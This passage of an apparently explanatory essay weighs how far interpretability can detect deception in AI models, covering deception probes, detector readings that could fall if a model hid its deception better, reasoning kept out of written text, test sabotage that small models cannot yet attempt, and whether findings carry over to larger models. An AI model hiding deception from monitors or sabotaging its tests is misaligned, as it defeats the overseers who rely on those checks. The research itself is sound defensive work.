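Another reply argued that developers only need to know whether a model's deception is high and rising or low and falling, which is less demanding than ruling it out everywhere in the model. This is easier to measure if the detector makes the same errors each time. But the readings would also fall if the model were getting better at hiding its deception.

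Someone else cited a linear probe built by Apollo Research that seemed to detect strategic deception with 95 to 99% accuracy. Nanda answered that it would be shocking if probes could detect anything with more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs in new generations of models, though they might in a well-studied setting.

The strongest defence of interpretability in the discussion holds even if interpretability is unreliable. If a safe model and a dangerous one pass exactly the same tests, only other evidence can tell them apart. This argument has become stronger since, because models have begun to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. It gives developers a good reason to look inside a model, but finding nothing there doesn't prove that a dangerous behaviour is absent.

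### From small models to large ones

Researchers can run the most thorough checks on small open models, but large models pose the greatest risks. There is some reason to hope that the results carry over. Cammarata reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. If that is right, comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning may work at any size.

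Even if a method works on a larger model, its findings from a smaller one may not hold there. Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent trends across two models of nearly the same size, because the training methods that made a quirk easy to find in OLMo did not reliably do so in Gemma. Going from 1 billion parameters to several hundred billion changes the architecture, training data and abilities all at once. It is also hard to guess whether a flaw would be easier or harder to find in the larger model. Larger models gave better answers through introspection adapters, but they can also do more reasoning that never appears in their text.

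Findings that a small model lacks a dangerous behaviour are the least likely to hold for larger models. A small model may show no sign of sabotaging its tests because it can't recognise a test or plan that far ahead. The analysis could be entirely correct and still be no evidence about a larger model that can do both. Finding a failure in a small model is more useful. For example, if an unlearning method only hides knowledge in a small model, the developer of a large one should check whether the knowledge is still there after using the same method before relying on it.

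Researchers could measure how well findings transfer between models of different sizes that share an architecture and training recipe. They would study the smallest model, then write down which parts of the next larger one should matter and how it should respond to particular interventions before examining it. Repeating this at each size would show how quickly the predictions get worse. The model organisms should come from several training methods, including distillation, because otherwise the predictions might succeed only because the researchers planted the flaw in the same easily readable way each time.
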